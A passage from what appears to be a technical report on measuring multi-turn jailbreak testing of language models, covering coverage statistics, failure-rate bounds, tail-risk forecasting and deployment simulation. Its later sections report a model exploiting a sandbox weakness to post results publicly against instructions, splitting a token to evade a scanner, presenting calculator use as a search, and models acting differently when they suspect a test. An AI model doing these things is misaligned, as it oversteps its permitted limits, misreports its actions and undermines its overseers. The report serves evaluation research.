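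Coverage is harder to count when a conversation uses several tactics. In a small test with eight successes per tester, PIMiner appeared to cover nearly twice as many techniques as AutoPI, largely because each of its attacks combined about five techniques. Long conversations will have the same advantage over short ones. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated multi-turn testers, deals with this by labelling each turn separately and converting the labels into shares. If a five-turn conversation uses one tactic in the first turn and another in the remaining four, it counts as 20% the first tactic and 80% the second.

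Measuring variety by the distance between texts is also risky, because topic can affect the distance much more than tactic does. *CoFiBreak* measured how similar pairs of attack prompts were, on a scale where 1 means that their vectors point the same way. Prompts with the same harmful request and the same tactic averaged 0.717. Changing the tactic lowered the average only to 0.649, while changing the request lowered it to 0.347. Without a correction for topic, a tester that used one tactic on 50 topics would appear to have used very varied attacks.

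### Estimating the failures nobody has found

The indices describe only the failures that a tester has found. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same data to estimate how often the tester would find something new if it continued. Let *n* be the number of successes and *f*₁ the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. Then:

Chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 30 of a tester's 200 successes are of a kind that appeared only once, about 15% of that tester's further successes will be of a new kind.

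To see why, we can remove one success from the 200 and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. The kind will be missing only if that success was the only one of its kind. This is true of 30 of the 200, so a success drawn at random would be of a kind not found among the rest 15% of the time.

I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it largely to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code. *STADS* (2018) brought the method to software testing by treating each new behaviour of a program like a new species in an ecological survey.

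The missing 15% is a share of future successful attacks, not of the kinds of failure, so it could be a single kind or a thousand rare ones.

On average, the estimate is slightly too high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulations, so a single estimate is not a safe upper bound, although the paper's title calls it one.

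The margin of error can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no more than:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With 200 successes and 95% confidence, that is 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 51%. Getting the guaranteed error down to five points would take over 10,000 successes. The usual error is much smaller than the guarantee. A standard approximation also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice:

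Standard error ≈ √[((f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂/n) / n]

If ten kinds appeared twice, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator defines a "kind". If the evaluator splits every kind by language, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If every conversation counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. The estimate means little unless the evaluator fixes the categories beforehand and publishes them.

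If a very safe model has no failures to classify, the evaluator can classify all its replies instead and use the share that are the only example of their kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the equivalent for software, where the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of exposing a first error. If 8 of 200 safe conversations each ended in a kind of reply that appeared only once, the estimated bound would be 4%, with the same uncertainty as before.

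The estimate's biggest limitation is that it applies only to the tester that produced the data. Suppose all 200 successes come from role-play, in a handful of kinds that each appeared many times. The estimate is 0%, but someone who never uses role-play might immediately succeed another way. In the AutoPI comparison, all four programs attacked the same model, yet six techniques, including language switching and fiction, worked only for AutoPI, and another three worked only for its rivals.

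For the same reason, the formula means something different when the data come from users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a testing program's results reflect its own way of generating inputs, while reports from users reflect how people use the software. An evaluator who applied the estimate to failures in a random sample of real conversations would learn how often the failures users encounter will be of a new kind, which red-teaming results can't show.

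### When testers lose variety

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the tester stays the same, so it is biased when the tester learns during testing. In a 2021 paper at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this error adaptive bias. In the software tests they studied, the chance of finding a particular bug rose as the testing program learned.

Training can also narrow the range of attacks a tester tries. Tava (2026) measured this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote attacks on a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, and the two trained in turns over 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker had two training updates and the defender had one. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded. Tava ran the experiment three times.

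To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. Comparing attacks only within a request keeps differences in topic from hiding differences in tactic. Tava then divided this average by the attacker's average before training, so 1 means no loss of variety. To measure success, Tava tested the first attack on each request against the original defender.

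| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety left after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variety left, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attacker became far more successful but lost 37–39% of its variety. Longer attacks may explain some of the measured loss, since long texts tended to be closer together even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28–32%.

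The mix of tactics also changed. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three training updates to 63% in the last three. In the third run, though, they were only 32% of successes at the end, so training doesn't always lead to a single tactic.

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level, so a check after the first few updates would have suggested that training was making the attacker more varied.

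Tava tested only single-turn attacks between two small open-weight models, and decided to stop the experiment after seeing some of the results. Stopping this way can exaggerate an effect. Tava also didn't run the attacker against a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused the loss of variety. The results are a good reason to check whether multi-turn testers also lose variety, but they aren't evidence of how much.

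A test can look more complete than it is if the tester narrows the range of attacks it tries. Suppose 30 kinds of failure appear exactly once in the tester's first 200 successes, but only 6 do in its last 200. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 15% to 3%. This could mean that the tester has found nearly everything, or that it has stopped trying anything new. To avoid being misled, the evaluator can stop the tester from learning while collecting data for the estimate, and check whether earlier versions still find failures that the latest one misses.

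Rewarding a tester for new approaches, as mentioned earlier, may prevent some of the loss. *CoFiBreak* gave its tester extra reward for unusual tactics, but only when the attack worked. The tester found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful tactics as the strongest competing testers. This count used a different list of tactics from the one used in its training.

### A minimal coverage statement

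An evaluator can report most of this in a few lines. The following example uses the 50-conversation pairwise design and invented results.

> We tested Model X, version of 1 November, with the public product's safeguards on and account suspensions off. The tester was one automated program, which adapted its messages within each conversation but did not learn between conversations. The test covered 10 harm topics, 5 escalation styles, 5 lengths from 6 to 20 turns, and 4 languages. We ran 50 of the 1,000 combinations four times each. These 50 include every pair of values but not every set of three. Of the 200 conversations, 60 failed, and we sorted the failures into 14 kinds by the main tactic and the type of harmful reply. The most common kind accounted for 27 failures, and the Gini-Simpson index was 0.74. Nine kinds appeared only once. We estimate that 15% (roughly 5–25%) of further failures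 from this program, on these combinations, would be of a new kind. This estimate does not apply to other attackers. We had no sample of real conversations, so we do not know what share of real use this test resembles. We did not use human testers, and we did not test images, other languages, or attacks spread over several conversations.

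## What a finite test says about failure rates in deployment

An evaluator who runs 300 independent conversations and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 conversations without a failure, the upper bound *p* is 0.99%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would contain about 10,000 failures. At 95% confidence, the bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, for example, about one such test in 20 would find no failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

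If a test finds failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on 2 of 200 questions against Claude Fable 5.1, which gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply this interval to the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They also search the model's possible replies for harmful ones, which gives a guaranteed lower bound even when the chance is tiny. A claim that failures are rare needs an upper bound, because a lower bound shows only that the model fails at least that often.

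### What the 1% bound assumes

The first assumption is that the conversations are independent. Escalation tests often break it, because good scenarios are expensive to write and evaluators run each one several times. Suppose the 300 conversations are 30 scenarios run ten times each. The survey statistician's correction for this is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, recommends for model evaluations:

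design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 conversations give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. The evaluator can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, since every result is the same, and has to take it from an earlier test that found some. A tester that learns between conversations also breaks the independence assumption, as well as biasing the Good-Turing estimate.

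The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. An escalation test deliberately uses difficult conversations, so its failure rate will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use, but it may be lower than the rate for an attacker with a better method. Running 300 ten-turn conversations without a failure also gives no bound on the failure rate at turn 20.

The 1% bound on the true failure rate holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches 70% of them, the bound rises to 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%, which allows about 4,000 more failures per million conversations. Failures are harder to catch when the harm is spread over several replies.

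The evaluator also has to settle on the model and the test in advance. If a developer runs 300 conversations, finds six failures, trains the model to avoid them and runs the same 300 again, finding no failures the second time is weak evidence about how the model will behave in new conversations.

Finally, a test's failure rate applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can recognise the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 99–100% of conversations from several standard evaluations. None of these evaluations was an escalation test, but a simulated user who escalates steadily from level 0 to level 5 could be just as easy to recognise.

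### Counting conversations instead of replies

A tester with 300 clean ten-turn conversations has 3,000 clean replies, and might report that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but that is the rate per reply. A ten-turn conversation has ten chances to fail, so its failure rate could still be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, which is the same limit the tester would get by counting conversations instead of replies.

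The same problem affects guarantees built up turn by turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that these guarantees weaken exponentially over a conversation. If a model is at least 99% likely to stay safe at each turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for 50 turns is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The paper gets tighter guarantees by using the tendency of conversations to stay within a few recognisable subject areas.

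Once there are failures, counting replies also makes the result look too precise, because a model that has started to comply will often continue. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the standard error for this:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

*SE*₀ is the standard error that treats all *n* replies as independent, *s* is a reply's score and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different replies from the same conversation, in both orders. Suppose six of the 300 conversations fail, each with five harmful replies, so that 1% of all replies are harmful. Treating the replies as independent gives a margin of ±0.36 percentage points, while the corrected margin is ±0.79.

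Cisco's multi-turn results show how much this can matter. Conley and Chang calculated their margins from the number of attacks, about 466 per model. Those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, if the 1,456 conversations were spread evenly over the 15 models. The table gives the margin for a model with a 25% success rate.

| Correlation between attacks in a conversation | Equivalent number of independent attacks | 95% margin |
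|---|---|---|
| 0 | 466 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 161 | ±6.7 points |
| 1 | 97 | ±8.6 points |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 8.5 points in this test. If the attacks are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points and GPT-5.4 is clearly worse. If only the conversations are independent, the margin is about 11 points and the two models may be equally safe. Conley and Chang warn that their intervals may understate the uncertainty, but they attribute this to the formula working poorly with small samples, not to the grouping of attacks. If all the models faced the same conversations, comparing them conversation by conversation might narrow the margin.

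The conversation is the right unit when each one has its own scenario. When several conversations pursue the same harmful goal, the goal is the better unit, since a model with a weak spot on that goal will tend to fail most of those conversations. The correction becomes unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. Anthropic's self-harm test of Fable 5.1 probably had about five scenarios, far fewer than that minimum.

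*Lumos* (2025) bounds the failure rate per conversation. It starts with a graph of related questions, each designed to elicit harm, and builds a three-turn conversation by moving at random from one question to a neighbouring one. A second version picks the next question according to whether the model complied. Each test draws 1,000 conversations and reports a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The samples are independent because the program draws every conversation in the same way, but the interval applies only to three-turn conversations from that graph.

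### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model may pass every conversation in a test and still have come close to failing some of them, which a count of failures doesn't show. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

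Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures at a scale that nobody has tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query in the test, estimate the chance *p* that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each chance to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share *S* of queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
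4. Extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, and convert the score back to a chance. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In many kinds of data, the highest values become rarer in this regular way.

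Suppose we estimate from a test of 1,000 queries that one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If *p* is this minimum chance, then on the line through those two points, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds.

| One query in | Has at least this chance of eliciting the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
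| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

The same line can forecast how many queries will have more than a given chance of producing the behaviour, or the chance that at least one reply will show it. The second figure can be high even if every query is unlikely to produce the behaviour. If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

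Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each subject, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, all of which are now old. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

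The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. But many of the chances were so small that even a large ratio between forecast and truth made little practical difference. In percentage points, the average error was always below two.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation. But a user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked each for a key term. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

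### How the forecast has held up

Later work has reduced the number of replies needed for the first step. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then count each harmful reply in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method gives a usable estimate of a 1-in-10,000 chance from about 500 replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

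Their results also show that the risk from a single query can depend heavily on its wording. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, rewording raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who tests only one wording may therefore learn more about that wording than about how the model handles the subject.

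Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the riskiest of the other 70%. But they split the set at random, so different wordings of the same request could fall on both sides, and the set they predicted was little more than twice the size of the set they used to predict it. A forecast for deployment has to cover new requests and a much larger scale.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the method a harder test, using real messages labelled "toxic" from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measures the chance that a model's reply will begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

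They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. To show how the second assumption can fail, they built a game in which a model guards a password and an especially effective kind of prompt makes up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test misses that kind, the line describes only the weaker prompts, and a better method of fitting it would not help.

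Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. They acknowledge that this training may lower the model's risk score without making it safer, and suggest checking the model with measurements not used in training.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour without extrapolating. Their program samples random prompts, keeps the share with the worst replies, generates variations that do at least as badly, and repeats. If it keeps one in ten each time, three rounds reach behaviour that one prompt in 1,000 would produce. Ordinary red teaming also finds bad prompts, but it doesn't show how common they are. The experiments covered excessively long and repetitive replies, not harmful ones,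 and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### From single queries to escalating conversations

All of these experiments used single messages. The simplest way to extend the forecast to conversations is to treat everything through the last user message as one long query. The mathematics stays the same, but the forecast then has the usual weakness of tests that continue another model's conversations.

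An evaluator could also estimate the chance that a whole conversation fails, starting from a given scenario. This needs a simulated user and many complete runs. With 1,000 scenarios, 100 runs of each and ten turns per run, the evaluator would need a million replies. Angell and colleagues sketch how their more efficient sampling method could work here, but leave testing it to future work. The weights would multiply across turns. If the altered model is twice as likely as the original model to write each of ten replies, the conversation gets a weight of only 1/1,024. A few conversations with unusually large weights could then dominate the estimate.

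A bigger obstacle is that the forecast treats deployment queries as more random draws from the pool used in the test. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and did not study changes in the kinds of query between test and deployment. Someone who escalates chooses each message based on the previous reply, and may share a successful method with a thousand other people. Their next million messages would not resemble a million more draws from the original pool.

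For now, the method is best suited to fixed conversation histories. An evaluator could sample 1,000 partial conversations that have reached level 3 of the severity ladder, add a level 4 request to each, and forecast the worst result among 100,000 such conversations. That would give useful warning of near misses, as long as the sample included many escalation tactics and the evaluator checked the forecast against a larger set.

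### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI uniformly sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated judge then labelled the new replies.

The simulation predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. It also predicted that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and those in mental health conversations would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These rates are for the model's output before any system-level safeguards.

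OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 12 or 8.3 in 100,000. This figure compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's real behaviour, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces a known model, not how well it predicted GPT-5.6. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation since making them.

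OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for earlier models with what happened after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around tenfold, with one exception. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

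Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, they found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate than assuming the rates would match the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed, which makes that assumption hard to improve on.

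Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's logs. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, even though the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

### What a replay misses about escalation

The older model wrote all the replies before the last one, which can bias the estimate. When Williams and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own, no estimate for GPT-5.4 changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement.

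This is reassuring for ordinary conversations but may not apply to escalation. If the new model refuses at turn 3, a real user may give up, rephrase or try another approach, and the original turn 4 never happens. If the new model is more compliant, the user may ask for something worse. Replaying a single reply can't show either outcome, and the few conversations where this matters would hardly affect the averages that OpenAI checked.

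The sampling method also affects how much weight long conversations get. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a uniform sample of conversations, while Williams and colleagues sampled user messages. If 90 conversations have two turns and ten have 50, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 74% of the turns. A sample of messages would therefore contain far more from late in long conversations, where a gradual decline would show.

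The GPT-5.6 sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations with images or other media. The earlier study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and developers using the API. A person planning something harmful has reason to refuse data sharing or use a temporary chat, so these exclusions could remove attackers more often than other users.

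Even a complete sample would contain few attackers. If one conversation in 100,000 is a deliberate escalation, a sample of 300,000 contains about three. The new model could fail in all three, and this would raise its average failure rate by only one per 100,000 conversations. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and presents the method as a complement to red teaming.

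Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier picks out the 0.1% of conversations that look most like escalation, and the evaluator replays 5,000 of them. If the model fails in 2% of these, such conversations add 2 failures per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate. A uniform sample of 5,000 would have contained about five of them, too few to estimate their failure rate. Heavier sampling would greatly improve the estimate for escalations that resemble past ones, but it would still miss those that the classifier overlooks and those that people invent after the release.

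### An average, a maximum and a determined tester

The three approaches estimate different quantities, which can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose a million conversations include 100 by determined attackers, half of whom succeed. The other 999,900 are ordinary conversations, and the model fails in 20 of them.

| Method | What it estimates | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | The average failure rate over past kinds of use | About 7 in 100,000, if the sample includes the attackers |
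| Extreme-value forecast | The highest chance of failure among many similar queries | Could be close to 100% |
| Red teaming with adaptive testers | How often a determined person succeeds | 50% |

If an update let every attacker succeed, the average failure rate would rise only from 7 to 12 in 100,000. OpenAI's simulation has had errors larger than that increase. If the update instead halved the failures in ordinary conversations, the average would fall to 6 in 100,000, even though attackers would succeed as often as before.

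The simple bound works for any of these quantities if the evaluator counts the units the claim is about. A claim about determined attackers requires counting people or independent teams, not their messages. If 20 skilled testers each spend a week on a model and none succeeds, up to 14% of similar testers might still succeed, even if the 20 sent 100,000 messages between them.

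## Whether multi-turn testing can support a claim that a deployed system is safe

A bound on the failure rate applies to people like the testers, attacking the system that the testers attacked. A developer who calls a product safe is claiming more than that. The argument from multi-turn testing to safety goes roughly like this:

1. The tests included the routes that real attackers take.
2. The testers were at least as able and persistent as real attackers.
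3. The system they tested is the one people use.
4. The model doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.
5. Fixes made after the tests also stop attacks that nobody tried.
6. The developer named an acceptable failure rate beforehand, and the measured rate was below it.
7. So the deployed system is safe enough against these attackers.

The first five premises are needed to apply a test result to real use, and the sixth is needed to judge from a failure rate whether the system is safe. If any of them is false, the tests don't show that the system is safe, though it may be.

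GPT-5.6 is a good test case because its July 2026 system card describes an unusually large testing effort and also reports that outsiders kept getting past the safeguards. OpenAI says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and that an attacker should need considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak. This is a narrower claim than saying the model is safe without qualification, but it still depends on most of the premises.

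### The routes that attackers take

OpenAI ran its adaptive multi-turn test on the model without the system's safeguards. The four private companies that attacked the system with its safeguards on concentrated on universal jailbreaks. The card therefore has no results for ordinary escalation towards a single goal against the whole system.

The focus on universal jailbreaks follows from OpenAI's argument about long cyberattacks. But someone with little skill who wants one harmful answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and these tests provide much less evidence about the risk from that person.

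Outsiders can check a premise like this only if the developer writes down which attackers it considered. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, asks companies to set out the sequence of steps an attacker must take and to state the main assumptions of the threat model. A reader could then check which steps the tests covered.

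No such list will include routes that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

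These cases have the same structure as gradual escalation, since each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome OpenAI would not have allowed. But nobody was trying to misuse the model, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI's tests miss escalating users. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

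### Testers with more access than attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says they often took only hours to develop. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

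The institute had also jailbroken the previous model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the jailbreak took under six hours.

OpenAI let the institute read material that real attackers don't get to see: the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels as they came in. An outsider whose message is blocked has to guess which safeguard blocked it and why, and may lose the account in the process. "Within hours" is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

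The published results don't show how much the testers' access helped them, but even a large advantage may not protect the system for long, because there are many more attackers than testers and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it. Suppose testers need five hours on average to find a jailbreak, and their access makes them 20 times as fast, so that an outsider needs 100 hours on average. If 200 outsiders each try for one hour, and every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. The real chance is probably lower, since beginners repeat each other's ideas and few of them make as much progress in an hour as someone who has already worked for 99.

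There is also some evidence that special access isn't always necessary. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

The institute's results disprove a claim that nobody could beat the GPT-5.6 safeguards it tested. They are weaker evidence against a claim that few outsiders would succeed, which is closer to what OpenAI says.

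### The system that people use

Outside testers attacked GPT-5.6 through an interface that mirrored the product, which is much closer to real use than testing the bare model. The private companies tested for over a month, but the product kept changing because OpenAI fixed the problems they found along the way. The launch version was presumably safer than the versions they broke, but it had also been tested the least.

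Results from the bare model can still provide evidence about the product. Safeguards around a model mostly remove harmful replies, so on the same messages the product should seldom fail more often than the model alone. A very low failure rate for the bare model is therefore reassuring, but a high one does not show how often the product fails.

On the adaptive multi-turn test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so any improvement in the product's resistance to those attacks had to come from the other safeguards. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. A stricter classifier would raise that figure even if skilled attackers got through as often as before.

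The product sometimes answers with a different model. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cyber request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If an escalating conversation triggers the classifiers at turn 6, the user may get that reply from Opus 4.8, which a test of Fable 5 alone would not show. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states which configuration each test used, so readers can at least tell whether a result describes what the public gets.

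### When the model suspects a test

A model that identifies a conversation as a likely test might act more carefully than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also act carelessly because it treats a toy environment as having no real consequences, and so look less safe than it is.

OpenAI looks for this by using another model to read the tested model's written reasoning. It calls reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring "metagaming", and says that tests where it occurs can be treated like tests the model saw during training. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, particularly in impossible coding tasks. It did so almost never when it continued real conversations. OpenAI didn't report a rate for the jailbreak test.

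The possible effect on a safety claim is easy to work out for the worst case. Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test, suspects a share *a* of the test conversations, and never suspects a real one. Then:

real failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − a)

A measured failure rate of 1% corresponds to a real rate of about 1.1% if the model flags a tenth of the test conversations as likely tests, and 10% if it flags nine-tenths. This assumes that the model never fails in conversations it flags and never flags real use.

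OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on internal coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with newer models. Astra showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 8.83% of its attempts, GPT-6 Sol in 4.76% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.56%, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Suspicion at such low rates would change the results little. GPT-6 Sol had about 36% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where any of the three models had shown suspicion.

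These figures count only the suspicions a model writes down, and newer models have more control over what they write. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. This makes a low count less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra hides its suspicions when nobody asks it to.

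Evaluators can also check whether a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, even if they can't read its reasoning. They could put the same escalation into a realistic conversation and an obviously artificial one, and see whether the model fails more often in the realistic one.

### Whether fixes reach new attacks

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 is an example of a successful fix. OpenAI measured the best jailbreak it found by counting how many tasks an attacker could complete with it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that each take hundreds of interactions with software tools.

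| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The safeguards already stopped most of the attacks, and the fixes stopped the rest. But OpenAI makes clear that the 0% applies only to this one attack. The institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones, so those fixes did not protect against enough other attacks.

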